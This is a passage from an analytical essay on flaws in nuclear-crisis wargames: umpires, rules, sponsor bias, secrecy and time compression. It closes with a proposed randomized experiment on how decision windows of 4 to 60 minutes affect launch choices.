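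The rules also encouraged escalation. Ambassadors could not talk privately, and all messages between the superpowers went through the control team. Players therefore tended to read a diplomatic note without a military move as weakness, and a team that waited often lost options it wanted to keep. Averch and Lavin thought a real crisis might escalate much more slowly, because governments would have more diplomatic options at each stage. They were less sure that it would stop at a lower level of violence.

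These restrictions matter especially for claims about time. If the rules take away a team's options whenever it waits, the team has a reason to hurry that may not exist outside the game. But Averch and Lavin pointed out that leaders in real crises also focus narrowly and run short of time, so not every restriction makes a game less realistic.

Umpires can also make honest mistakes. One official told GAO that a research center couldn't properly judge players' moves because it lacked knowledge of certain underwater capabilities. Letchford and colleagues object that human umpires cannot treat every group exactly the same way.

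Fixed rules put every group under the same conditions. Schneider and colleagues used no umpire, and the models in Rivera and colleagues' games picked from 27 preset options, according to *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*. But fixed rules may still favor one kind of choice, as Payne's did when they rewarded the side that escalated further. Slovic and colleagues point out that leaving "no launch" off a list of options has a similar effect. *Wargame Pathologies* (2019) proposes examining each element of a game for the ways it could fail, which might catch such problems before anyone plays.

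League and Dawson add that games strongly bias players toward action. People who have set aside an afternoon to play may want something to happen. Averch and Lavin's players also neglected moves with slow or scattered effects, probably because they felt such moves would make little difference in the game.

The bias is not overwhelming in every game. In Schneider and colleagues' first scenario, teams relied mostly on diplomacy, sanctions and defensive military measures. In the second, the rival had invaded their country, but only 37 percent of teams launched an invasion in return.

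A bias that affects every group equally does little harm to a comparison between short and long decision windows, unless it is so strong that almost everyone acts. If 90 percent of players launch when they have an hour, a shorter window can raise the rate by at most ten percentage points, so even a strong effect would be hard to detect. Researchers therefore need a scenario in which a fair number of players hold back when given plenty of time.

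Researchers can use the game Tantalus to detect decisions not to act. Players first choose a plan, then receive any threats from other players and can change their minds. Because the game records both choices, researchers can distinguish a player who stood down from one who never meant to attack. A game about deadlines could record choices in the same way to test whether people use extra minutes to reconsider.

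### Sponsors and secrecy

An organization that pays for a wargame often has a stake in its outcome. Officials told GAO that designers can build a game to reach a predetermined conclusion or skew it with unrealistic assumptions. Contractors have a financial reason to please the sponsor, and some military staff may want to avoid embarrassing their superiors. Officials at one military command suspected that an aerospace company had used a wargame to promote systems it was selling. CNAS's *The DOD Needs a Joint Wargaming Center* (2022) says that many games produce reports based on bad data and influenced by institutional and personal bias.

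Wargamers have some protection against this pressure. Federally funded research centers can refuse a job that would compromise their objectivity, and contractors say they keep their wargamers separate from their acquisition offices. Staff at the Naval War College told GAO that they can resist a sponsor because they don't report to the same commanders. GAO recommended that the Pentagon assess the risks of its arrangements with wargame providers. The Pentagon agreed, but according to GAO, it had not reported any progress by December 2025.

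Secrecy makes sponsors' influence harder to detect. The Pentagon usually classifies its wargames, on which 35 of its organizations reported spending at least $279 million between 2017 and 2021. Even people with clearances cannot easily find the results. Most organizations don't have to add their games to the central repository, and several officials who run wargames did not know it existed. GAO concluded that this difficulty in finding results limits efforts to combine them across games about the same adversary or scenario.

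Secrecy was already a problem in 1977, when Mandel wrote about political games. He had read transcripts of the Pentagon's games as an intern at the CIA, but they were highly classified, so for professional games he had to rely on unclassified ones from RAND and MIT.

If dramatic games are more likely to become public, the known games will give a distorted picture. Suppose the Pentagon plays 40 nuclear crises and four end in nuclear war. Two of those four become public, along with two of the other 36. Half of the publicly known games then end in nuclear war, compared with 10 percent of all the games. Nobody outside the government can say how large this distortion is, but Proud Prophet is probably famous partly because its simulated war killed half a billion people.

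Officials have a reasonable case for some secrecy. They told GAO that designers without access to classified information can produce less realistic games and lead participants to the wrong conclusions. But a government can protect weapons data and still publish how many times it played a game, how long players had to decide and how they chose. The Marine Corps plans to publish unclassified versions of its major wargame reports within 90 days.

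Wider reform has been slow. By GAO's latest count, the armed services had carried out three of its ten recommendations, all three about wargamers' education and qualifications. The recommendation to share data across the Pentagon was still open in December 2025.

### Game time and clock time

As in the Cold War games, time in a wargame's scenario seldom passes at the same rate as real time. Players may therefore face no time pressure in a game about a short decision window, or be rushed in a game about a slow crisis.

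Designers have good reasons to let playing time differ from the time in the scenario. Players need time to read the scenario, learn the rules and write down their plans, and a week-long crisis is too long to play in real time. The mismatch does little harm if the aim is to find out which plans people prefer. But if the scenario allows minutes and the players have an hour, the game can't show whether they think worse in a hurry, though it can show how they respond to the threat of losing their missiles.

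Averch and Lavin varied the schedule across their three games. The first took two afternoons and the second took five mornings. In the third, the teams met on alternate mornings over two weeks, which gave them more chance to do research and consult other people. Yet they saw similar moves and doctrines in all three games. This is slight evidence that extra time changed little, but the games also differed in their crises and in how the teams were organized. Even the most hurried players had far more time than a president would during a missile attack.

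To test the claim about decisions made in minutes, researchers have to run the wargame in real time. This also makes each play shorter and cheaper, since a seven-minute decision takes only seven minutes to play.

### An experiment that would test the claim

The closest existing experiment is the survey in *Shooting From the Hip*, which used time pressure to make some American adults answer by intuition. Those forced to decide quickly chose a more forceful and aggressive response. This is direct evidence that hurry can change what people choose. But the researchers wanted to capture gut feelings before people had time to contemplate, and a president with seven minutes has some time to think. The result also does not show that decision quality fell, because a more aggressive choice is not always a worse one.

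A better test would put each participant alone in the role of a leader, with recorded advisers who say the same things every time. This would lose little realism, because an American president decides alone. Each person would also count as an independent play, so the comparison that needed 930 people in teams of five would need only 186.

Researchers would randomly give participants 4, 7, 10, 15 or 60 minutes. The country would be fictional, so nobody would know that a real missile could not take an hour to arrive. Everything else would be the same in all five groups:

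- the briefing, which everyone receives before the clock starts
- the sensor reports, with nothing new arriving later
- a folder of background documents that participants may read or ignore
- the options, including an explicit choice not to launch
- the share of the country's missiles that an attack would destroy

Participants could choose an option and change it until time ran out. The record would show whether people in the groups given more time used it to reconsider, or decided early and waited.

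Half the participants in each group would see a weak warning from one sensor, and the other half a strong warning from two independent sensors. If the difference between the two launch rates shrinks as the time to decide gets shorter, participants are paying less attention to the evidence. But detecting a change in that difference takes about four times as many people as detecting an equally large change in the overall launch rate.

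Judges would also score how well each person decided, without knowing how much time that person had. They would agree beforehand on what to score, such as whether the participant asked if the warning might be false and compared at least two options. Judges could easily tell a four-minute recording from an hour-long one, so assistants could turn each recording into a short summary in a standard format, with all times removed. The judges would then guess which group each summary came from. If they guessed much better than chance, the researchers would know that the summaries still revealed the time limit.

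With five groups, researchers could compare each time limit with the next one up and look for a sudden jump. Four comparisons increase the risk of a false positive, so each must meet a stricter standard. To detect a jump from 30 to 50 percent, each group would need about 133 people, or 665 in all, which is still fewer than played Tantalus. A gradual rise of 20 points over the whole range would be too small to detect between neighboring groups, so researchers would also have to test for a trend across all five.

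Officers and officials should take part as well as students, with each group divided evenly among the time limits. There would probably be too few officials to draw separate conclusions about them, but the researchers could at least check whether the time limits affected them in the same direction as the other participants. The researchers should also publish their plan before they start and release the results whatever they find, so that the study isn't withheld because a sponsor objects or the results are disappointing.

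A sixth group could help separate the effect of hurry from the effect of fearing the loss of the missiles. Its members would have seven minutes in the scenario, but the game would pause for up to an hour while they thought. If they launched less often than the ordinary seven-minute group, the lack of time to think would probably explain the difference. If they launched just as often, giving leaders more time to think would not help much unless it also gave them new information or made waiting less risky.
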